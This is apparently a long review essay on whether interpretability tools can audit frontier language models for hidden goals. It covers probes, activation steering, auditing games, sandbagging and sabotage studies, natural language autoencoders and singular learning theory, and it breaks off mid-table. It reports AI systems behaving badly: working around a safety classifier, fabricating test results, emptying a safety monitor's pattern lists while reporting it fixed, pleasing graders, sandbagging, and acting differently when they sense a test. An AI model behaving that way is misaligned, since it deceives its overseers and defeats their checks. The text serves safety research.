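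The internal evidence helps to judge the model's intent. In the first case, someone who read only the transcript would have to decide whether to believe the comment, and the features make the innocent explanation less likely. They add less in the second case, where the model had written out its reasons for widening the interval. But Anthropic chose both transcripts because it had already seen the misconduct, and it had enough reason to change the training without looking inside the model.

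Feature labels can also mislead. In another episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model planned to work around this by having the user add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked evading a check and did not show that the model thought doing so was wrong.

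Steering also gave some surprising results. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

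In a related experiment, the researchers cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue each one many times. Steering the model toward peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because it then deliberated more before acting. A developer who suppressed "paranoia" because it sounded dangerous would probably have made this model more destructive.

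By September, the analysis had become more automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes an AI investigator that compared what the model wrote with what its activations appeared to represent. The investigator found ten recurring patterns. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". The model could not run the game, and its decoded activations suggested that it represented the result as invented.

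Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment, and noted that earlier models had shown similar ones. This finding is limited because all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts. The study could therefore help explain visible problems, but it could hardly detect a model that behaves well while hiding its aims.

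### Changes to training

The best evidence that reading internals has changed something comes from routine monitoring of reinforcement learning. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking. It periodically sampled the model's attempts at training tasks, recorded each feature's highest value, and flagged attempts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged attempts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Staff then reviewed the most concerning groups.

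A top-1% threshold flags about one in a hundred ordinary attempts by construction, so a flag is weak evidence that the model is misaligned. It does give staff a reason to read the transcript, which can be worthwhile. In one flagged attempt, the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug in the task, had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. The result was valid, and a check on the output alone would probably have passed it. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered the plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding the attempt could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally binding.

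Anthropic says it "sometimes mitigated" training problems that this monitoring found. It never rewarded or penalised the model for the feature values. That is sensible, because training against a measurement can teach a model to evade it while keeping the behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again one model in two configurations, reported much broader monitoring, with probes run on every training transcript for most of post-training. Anthropic again says it addressed some of the problems the probes found and did not use their scores as a training signal.

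If these reports are accurate, reading a model's internals has changed training decisions, at least small ones. But Anthropic does not identify a specific fix, explain what it would have done without the probes, or say whether its behavioural monitoring had found the same problem. The method is at stage 4, and one well-documented fix would move it to stage 5.

In one case, Anthropic had detailed evidence but changed nothing. Its researchers found that Mythos 5 often represented the grader that would score its work, usually without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each attempt at a coding task, decoded the activations into words, and checked the results with probes. This grader awareness was most common in coding environments where a model could exploit an AI grader, and it increased there during training. In some attempts, the model appeared to choose its actions to please the grader.

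The researchers then suppressed the grader-awareness directions. This made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which is good evidence that the representation was helping the model earn reward. However, the effects were mostly on style, and grader awareness was low in real internal use. Anthropic made no change to training in direct response to the concern. That was reasonable given these results, though Anthropic did not test whether amplifying grader awareness makes the model cheat more, and the experiments used a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

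Simpler methods sometimes worked better than reading the model's internals. Anthropic tried to find out how post-training had made Mythos Preview more prone to cheating and overeagerness, but struggled to trace the change to particular features because a feature's effect often shifted during training. In some cases, it found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour.

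The review of training for Mythos 5.1 led to a more drastic change. Anthropic found that some environments for teaching computer use had rewarded hacks such as guessing credentials. It audited all of these environments, found that around half encouraged hacking or left an opening for it, and temporarily removed those from future training runs. Older models had been unable to find the openings. Anthropic based the change on the model's behavior in training and didn't need a theory of its internals.

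Research on smaller or deliberately damaged models suggests that white-box methods could give earlier warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) examines a failure in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code and looked for sparse autoencoder features that had become more active.

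One feature stood out, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the damaged copies reduced them. In some models trained on data that was only 5% incorrect, the feature was already more active although behavioural tests found no misalignment, so monitoring it could catch problems that black-box tests miss. In one case, training on about 120 examples of good code was enough to repair the damage.

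In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked at an earlier stage, the training data. Their automated procedure takes a description of a trait, prompts a model to show the trait or its opposite, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other to get a direction. They applied it to evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The further training moved a model along a direction, the more of the trait it tended to show afterward, with correlation coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

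To screen a dataset before training, the researchers compared each response in it with the one the model would have given on its own. If the dataset's response lay further along the "evil" direction, training on it was likely to push the model that way. In a test on a large collection of real chats, training on examples that scored high on this measure strengthened the trait, even after another model had filtered out the examples that showed it openly.

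Both studies are at stage 3. The OpenAI researchers knew which models they had damaged, and the data-screening researchers knew which traits to look for. Anthropic later used persona vectors on Mythos Preview, but it did so to study why the model took destructive actions. Screening training data is probably the more promising use, because it can change a decision before the developer pays for the training run.

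### Does the model think it is being tested?

Developers rely heavily on staged scenarios, so they need to know how often a model recognises them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed the scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then used the verbaliser to decode activations just before each of the model's replies. 83.0% of the turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, spoken or unspoken. 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually did not mention.

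According to the same card, about 29% of separate conversations contained unspoken awareness at some point. A majority of whole investigations, each of which can include several conversations, contained some awareness, although some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly. The 7.6% figure is correct but easy to misread, because a model that recognises a test in one turn may carry that recognition through the rest of the conversation.

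For comparison, the researchers decoded about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic and found awareness of being tested in seven, or roughly 0.3%. The model evidently distinguishes many tests from ordinary work. It was especially likely to do so in scenarios about being shut down, being given a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or coming across evidence of wrongdoing. Its alignment scores in those scenarios were not obviously different from those elsewhere.

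Steering allows a more direct check. If a model behaves well only because it knows that it is in a test, suppressing that knowledge should make it behave worse. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated it for Mythos 5, with some changes:

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | Being tested; being monitored; behaving differently when observed | Much the same three |
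| Strength, relative to a typical activation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Overall effect | Moderate rise in misaligned behaviour | Clear rise only for "behaving differently when observed" |
| Largest increases | Cooperation with human misuse | Accepting unverifiable authorisation; bypassing approval steps |
| Power-seeking and self-preservation | Limited effect | Stayed at low rates |

The results are mildly reassuring. Ordinary tests seem to make both models look somewhat better behaved than they are, but suppressing their awareness of being tested did not reveal power-seeking. For Mythos Preview, no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than the two previous Claude models did without steering. In the Mythos 5 tests, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway, so awareness of being tested may affect whether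 it acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

The experiment has serious weaknesses as a test for hidden aims. Suppression is only partial, since Anthropic had to stop at a strength that left Mythos Preview's output normal. The control directions for Mythos 5, which came from pairs of sentences about things like a train arriving or leaving, sometimes raised misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. One of the test-awareness directions probably also makes the model friendlier and more conversational. If a deceptive model recognised tests in a way that these directions don't capture, it would produce the same reassuring result. To measure the experiment's sensitivity, researchers would need to run it on models known to behave well only when they recognise a test.

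The June card also shows that Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness give different results. For audit scenarios built from real coding sessions, probe scores were about the same as in genuine sessions. Decoded activations showed markedly more awareness, and so did the model's answers when it was asked in an extra turn how likely the conversation was to be a test. Across all the scenarios, the three measures were only weakly correlated. They may be picking up different kinds of awareness, or some may be mostly noise. A developer checking whether its tests are realistic could reach different conclusions depending on the measure it used.

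Anthropic nevertheless remained fairly confident that it could test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, partly because suppression had a limited effect. It also had realistic data from its own internal use, and earlier models had behaved in the real world about as the tests predicted. The white-box evidence therefore influenced the assessment somewhat, but Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict without it.

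The white-box section of the Fable 5.1 card contains no suppression experiment. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

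These percentages can't be compared with the 7.6% or the 29% for Mythos Preview, because the method and unit differ. But the increase over the three most recent models is large, and the measure sounds more worrying because it concerns awareness that affects the model's behavior. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's good results. Repeating the suppression experiment would have helped, despite its faults.

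Anthropic released the model on November 9 and opened Fable 5.2 to all users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In April, the company had said the 29% rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model, but it did not say what rate would be too high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the new model's biological-risk tests, asking what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. Measurements of evaluation awareness are at stage 4 and will probably stay there until a developer commits in advance to acting on a bad result.

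### Probes that catch misuse

The most advanced use of probes is detecting dangerous requests from users. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which use the model's activations during a conversation to detect signs that the user wants help with a cyberattack. The main difficulty was that probes which worked on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because averaging over a long conversation dilutes the few passages that matter. The researchers got better results with designs that respond to the strongest evidence anywhere in the text, and with more varied training examples.

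They also combined the probe with a language model prompted to judge the conversation. The probe handles the clear cases using almost no compute and passes the uncertain ones to the slower judge. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Anthropic uses a similar system for Fable 5.1. Its probes pass suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and an older, less capable model may then take over the request.

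These probes are at stage 5 because a system now allows or blocks individual requests based partly on activations. They may also have contributed to release decisions. Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to the public only because of classifiers that block high-risk requests, and probes make such screening more practical because they use little compute. But classifiers that read only the text could probably do the same job with more compute, so it's hard to argue that any release depended on probes.

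Probes' success at catching misuse is fairly weak evidence that they can detect a model's own bad aims. Engineers can test a misuse probe by writing thousands of dangerous requests, mixing them with harmless ones, and measuring how often the probe is wrong. They can't test a probe for hidden aims this way, because nobody has a collection of frontier models known to be hiding bad aims. Errors also have very different consequences. A misuse probe that wrongly blocks a request annoys one user, and one that misses a dangerous request leaves other safeguards in place. A false alarm about a model's aims could delay a release for months, and a miss could lead the company that built the model to use a deceptive system throughout its own operations.

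## Could interpretability clear a model of hidden goals?

A developer can prove that a model has a hidden goal with one good example, but showing that it has none is harder, because an audit may find nothing either when there is no hidden goal or when it missed one. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know how reliably the audit detects hidden goals and have some reason to think that it covered every place where a goal could be.

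Coverage matters because sensitivity is an average over the models researchers tested. An audit that catches 90% of those models could still miss every model with a kind of flaw they never thought to include. The best protection would be a complete account of what the network computes. Nobody has one for a large language model, so in practice a clean verdict depends on measured sensitivity. Researchers measure it with auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a secret flaw and another group tries to find it.

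### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the target model acquired its flaw. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. To win, auditors had to work out that the model's motive was to exploit known errors in the scoring, and spotting individual biases was not enough.

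*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Some made good use of interpretability tools, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the model's training data. Four teams and one model are far too few to estimate how often such audits would find a hidden goal when there is one, and a team cannot repeat the task once it knows the answer.

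Researchers can have AI agents play the game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an investigator agent won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

Winning depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. However, the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. When those documents were left out, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching for incriminating text. A developer looking for a flaw that arose by accident might have no such text to find.

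Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a stronger or a weaker method to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

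| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

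The best three tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Those models matter most to a developer worried about concealment.

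White-box tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI governance. Two of the black-box tools did better still, with 15 of 16.

Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. It could use plain text completion but never tried it in two thirds of its runs. Steering for honesty made some models report misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. For the model that faked coding solutions, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator missed their significance and asked generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator would probably do better,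 so these rates are not an upper limit on what the tools can do.

The rates also differ somewhat from the sensitivity that matters for a release decision. Naming a hidden behaviour is harder than flagging that a model has one, although ten guesses make it easier. And because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, the test cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

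*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute with two sandbagging models, which hid an ability during tests, and three benign ones. The red team gave some models odd but innocent habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three benign ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

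Linear probes did better than black-box methods at one thing, correctly indicating deception in a sandbagging model across many tasks. But the innocent habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate error rates from one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice game.

Their most useful finding is that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. A developer may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without knowing whether it was hiding anything. There is no obvious equivalent for removing hidden goals, because a deceptive model already behaves well when someone shows it what good behaviour looks like.

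### Rehearsals of a real audit

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of deception and self-preservation patterns and reported that the service was fixed.

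An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models. The auditor classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. For the benign models, the auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50%, which was enough to classify them correctly but not enough to clear them.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its summaries, because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. The human found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring conversations. This result is encouraging for careful reading, but it involved no interpretability.

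It is also weaker evidence of sensitivity than a perfect score suggests. An audit that catches only 55% of saboteurs, roughly the minimum that could justify release in the earlier example with a 2% starting chance, would catch three out of three about one time in six. More importantly, nobody had trained these models to conceal what they were doing, as Treutlein and colleagues say in their title.

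In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic counts four exercises of this kind and says that its audits caught the misaligned models in the first three. Some of the supporting results are less clear-cut. The automated audit found 7 of 10 quirks that researchers had given a model through its instructions, and one of the three it missed, a form of passive underperformance on research, bears directly on the risks the update assesses. In another study, the audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their baselines. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, and also some concerning behaviour in the baselines, though less of it. Only the model from the 2025 game had been extensively optimised to make its flaw hard to discover.

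The audit missed the latest model's harmful behaviour because it never created the circumstances in which the model misbehaved, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. Anthropic's monitoring tools caught the behaviour and flagged the data the model had learned it from.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers are white-box tools that read a model's activations, which exist only for inputs the model is given. They have an advantage over behavioural tests only if a hidden disposition leaves some trace on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, like behavioural tests, they will miss it unless the test inputs include its trigger.

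### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found such a trace in the model from the 2025 game. Their method, the natural language autoencoder, is the source of the verbaliser that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description of it in ordinary words. The reconstructor R, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

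loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An activation is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out important information, so training pushes the verbaliser to include it. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to supply correct descriptions, since nobody knows what they are.

However, the loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on summaries written by another Claude model, and during the main training they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. To check for a code, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

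Reconstruction quality is scored from 0 (always guessing the average activation) to 1 (a perfect copy). The initial training reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8. Even the full training therefore leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. This matters little when looking for clues to a hidden goal, but it matters a good deal when trying to show that the model has none.

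The method has produced some good clues. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before any plausible cue in the text. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

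In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 a wrong result, and the model reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and noticed the discrepancy only as it replied. The researchers took this as evidence against planned deception, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported the account of where the answer came from.

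The researchers then gave the method to an agent auditing the model from the 2025 game. They trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented Oxford documents. The agent would typically get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and find the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. Even a generic question about hidden goals sometimes brought up the Oxford study by name.

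This is probably the best evidence so far that a white-box method can find a concealed motive, but it depended on favourable choices, such as placing the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from autoencoders at a later layer covered individual biases but never the motive. An auditor who did not know what to look for would not know which layer to choose. The autoencoder descriptions also did not help the agents find significantly more of the model's quirks.

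In tests on ordinary text, verbalisers also made false claims about the content at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The errors were usually related to the text's subject. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a verbaliser might name a famous chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

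But the researchers could verify only claims about the text. When a verbaliser reports that the model suspects a test or is hiding something, there is usually nothing to compare the report with, so the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower than for claims about the text. The researchers could check only that reports of evaluation awareness changed in the expected direction. Such reports became more common when the researchers steered the model toward thinking it was being tested, and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic.

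In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. These statements provided a partial check on the autoencoder, which detected less awareness of being tested than the model had stated. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the autoencoder often detected no suspicion even in tokens right next to the statement. Since the method can miss a thought that the model has just written down, its failure to detect an unwritten thought is weak evidence that the thought is absent.

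The verbaliser's computing demands also limit coverage, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information in a network may be impossible to put into words. A model might have a hidden trigger that it cannot describe but that a simpler mechanistic tool could detect.

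The method is at stage 4 on the readiness scale for finding problems, because Anthropic used it in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It is at stage 3 at best for showing that a model has no hidden goal, where it has succeeded once, on a model that Anthropic built for the purpose.

### Why deception probes are hard to check

A probe doesn't produce text, so its output cannot contain invented details. But to measure how well a deception probe works, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that suitable examples do not yet exist. The deception that matters most is strategic, meaning that the model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers would need to know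 the model's beliefs and goals, which the probe is supposed to reveal.

Some apparent deception by models has been compared to animal behaviour. An opossum that plays dead fools its predator by instinct, without planning to change what the predator believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something similar. A probe's success or failure at detecting this reflex may therefore not show how well it would detect a scheming model.

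Role-play also makes it harder to decide what a deception probe should detect. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret agent who must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to have written prompts like this one, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line isn't deceiving the audience, so it is unclear whether a good probe should flag this lie as deception.

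Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was mistaken when it called itself Qwen, and researchers who labelled the answer a lie would be training or testing their probe on a mislabelled example.

Researchers have some partial solutions. They can use cases in which a model writes out its intention to deceive, which makes the label fairly reliable. But a probe that only recognises written talk of deception would get a perfect score on these cases and fail on a model that doesn't write its intention down. Researchers can also look for any statement the model believes to be false, which is a broader and easier target, but they still have to establish what it believes. Or they can train models to deceive, but then they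 have to determine whether the model is planning its deception or repeating a trained reflex. They can test this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the model adapts its story to what its listener knows. That test takes careful work for each example, and a convincing error rate requires many examples.

Most of these difficulties apply equally to interpretability and to black-box lie detectors, such as those based on follow-up questions.

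### The dispute over reliable detection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets the most ambitious public target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the long-run aim to a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including deception and power-seeking. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability achieving this within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

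With 2027 weeks away, the results above are well short of the goal, though they do show progress. In 2026, agents could expose the Haiku model's motive without the right training data, which they had needed in 2025. But white-box tools added little or nothing on the hardest models in AuditBench. Even a method that detected most problems would not clear a model of deception, because deception could be among the problems it missed.

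Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. The argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would struggle to fake its internal processing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replies that this argument holds black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, even when a model isn't trying to defeat them. He suggests that high reliability might mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect any current approach to achieve that for a superintelligent system.

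He is more hopeful about the powerful but less than superintelligent systems that would come first. For those, he wants a portfolio of imperfect methods, including interpretability, because methods that fail in different ways are less likely to all miss the same problem. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

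Commenters on Nanda's post discussed how anyone could prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deceptive mechanism might be. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the behaviour of the tiny parts they address. Another objection was that a reconstruction can include information that nobody has understood, so a good score does not prove that the dangerous part is gone. The proposal is sound in principle but, given these figures, far from practical.

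One argument for interpretability is that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. A commercial model's words could therefore be a worse guide to its aims than the games suggest, and its activations might be relatively more informative. If so, AuditBench could understate the value of white-box tools. This would be worth testing, but no experiment seems to have done so.

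By December 2025 Nanda's team had turned to concrete tasks and simple methods, a change it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, because simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Leo Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two and argues that each side has missed something.

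For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the pragmatic approach is the better choice because it tests methods on tasks, which is how their sensitivity is measured and improved. But it offers no way to reach completeness. Showing that a network contains no hidden goal, rather than that a good search failed to find one, would probably require something like the understanding that Gao wants.

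### What would justify a clean verdict?

A developer could reasonably rely on a more modest verdict, that a search which nearly always finds hidden goals did not find one. This would require blind tests on models that had already passed the behavioural audit, with models without hidden goals mixed in and the alarm threshold fixed beforehand. To rule out a sensitivity below 90% with 95% confidence, auditors would have to catch 29 misaligned models in a row, or test more if they missed one. They would also have to succeed on models trained in different ways, since a method that works on one kind of training in AuditBench can be useless on another.

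Even then, the models would all have planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that developed during ordinary training might be spread more thinly. Unlike a goal that arose by accident, the flaw in the 2025 game also came with a name. The model had been trained on documents that named the flaw and described it at length, so there was a ready-made concept for a verbaliser to express.

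Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to beat the auditors, whereas natural flaws arise without anyone trying to hide them. It also trained the behaviour in directly, so the models could sandbag without any written reasoning that a monitor might have caught. Nobody knows whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find overall, so a developer can't simply lower a measured sensitivity by some safe margin.

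Natural failures that were discovered later would make a better test. Anthropic could use the early versions of Mythos Preview whose worst behaviour its evaluation suite missed. Researchers who did not know which versions had misbehaved could run white-box tools on saved copies of them, mixed with copies that had behaved well, using only inputs that had revealed no problem at the time. If the tools identified the right copies, that would show they can detect an unplanted disposition before it appears in behaviour. The disposition would be recklessness, which is easier to detect than a goal that a model is trying to hide, but if a method failed even this test, there would be little reason to trust it to clear a model of anything worse.

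## Could singular learning theory tell what training has put into a model?

An audit examines a finished model and can miss anything its test inputs don't reveal. Singular learning theory instead studies which solutions training is likely to find and how the data affects the outcome. Researchers have used it to measure how training examples shape a model's internal structure, and then to alter that structure by changing the data. They have done this in very small models and, in 2026, in reward models with up to 27 billion weights. Nobody appears to have used the theory to discover something about a frontier model that its developer did not already know.

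### Why different weights can give the same behaviour

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its output depends only on their sum. If fitting the data requires a sum of zero, then u = 1 and v = −1 work as well as u = 5 and v = −5. The weights that fit the data form a line, and no amount of data can single out one point on it. Large networks have a lot of this freedom, because some weights do nothing and a change in one weight can often cancel a change in another. Statisticians call such models singular. Much of classical statistics assumes that each setting of the weights gives a different model, so Sumio Watanabe developed a separate theory for singular models, described in his 2009 book.

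The theory measures the freedom around a solution as a volume. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, and leaving aside a slowly changing factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced as a measure of a single solution's complexity. If the loss in the example is (u + v)², the settings within ε of the best loss form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data fixed u and v separately, these settings would form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

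In simple cases like these, λ counts the directions that the data constrain. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of the distance, 1/4 if it rises only with the fourth power, and nothing if the direction is unused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, explains that a low λ therefore means many nearby settings do about equally well.

### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

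The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and shifts probability toward the settings that fit the data. After n data points, the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per data point, and the logarithm is natural. A lower F means a higher probability. The error term, nL, grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the complexity term, λ log n, grows much more slowly. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore be more probable than a complex, more accurate one when there is little data, and less probable when there is more.

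Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler one and a λ 50 higher. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about n = 54,500.

| Data points (n) | Gain from lower loss (0.01n) | Cost of complexity (50 log n) | More probable solution |
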